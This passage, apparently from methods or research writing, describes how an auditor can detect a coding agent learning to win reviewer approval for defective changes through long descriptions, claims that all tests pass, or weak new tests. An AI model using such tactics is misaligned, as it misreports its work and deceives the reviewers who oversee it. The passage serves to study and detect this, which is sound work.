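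An auditor can look only at defective changes and check which features go with approval, such as long descriptions, claims that all tests pass, or new tests that check very little. If those features also become more common from one version of the agent to the next, the agent may be learning to use them. Task difficulty could produce the same association, so the auditor then adds or removes a feature in otherwise identical changes to see whether reviewers' verdicts change.
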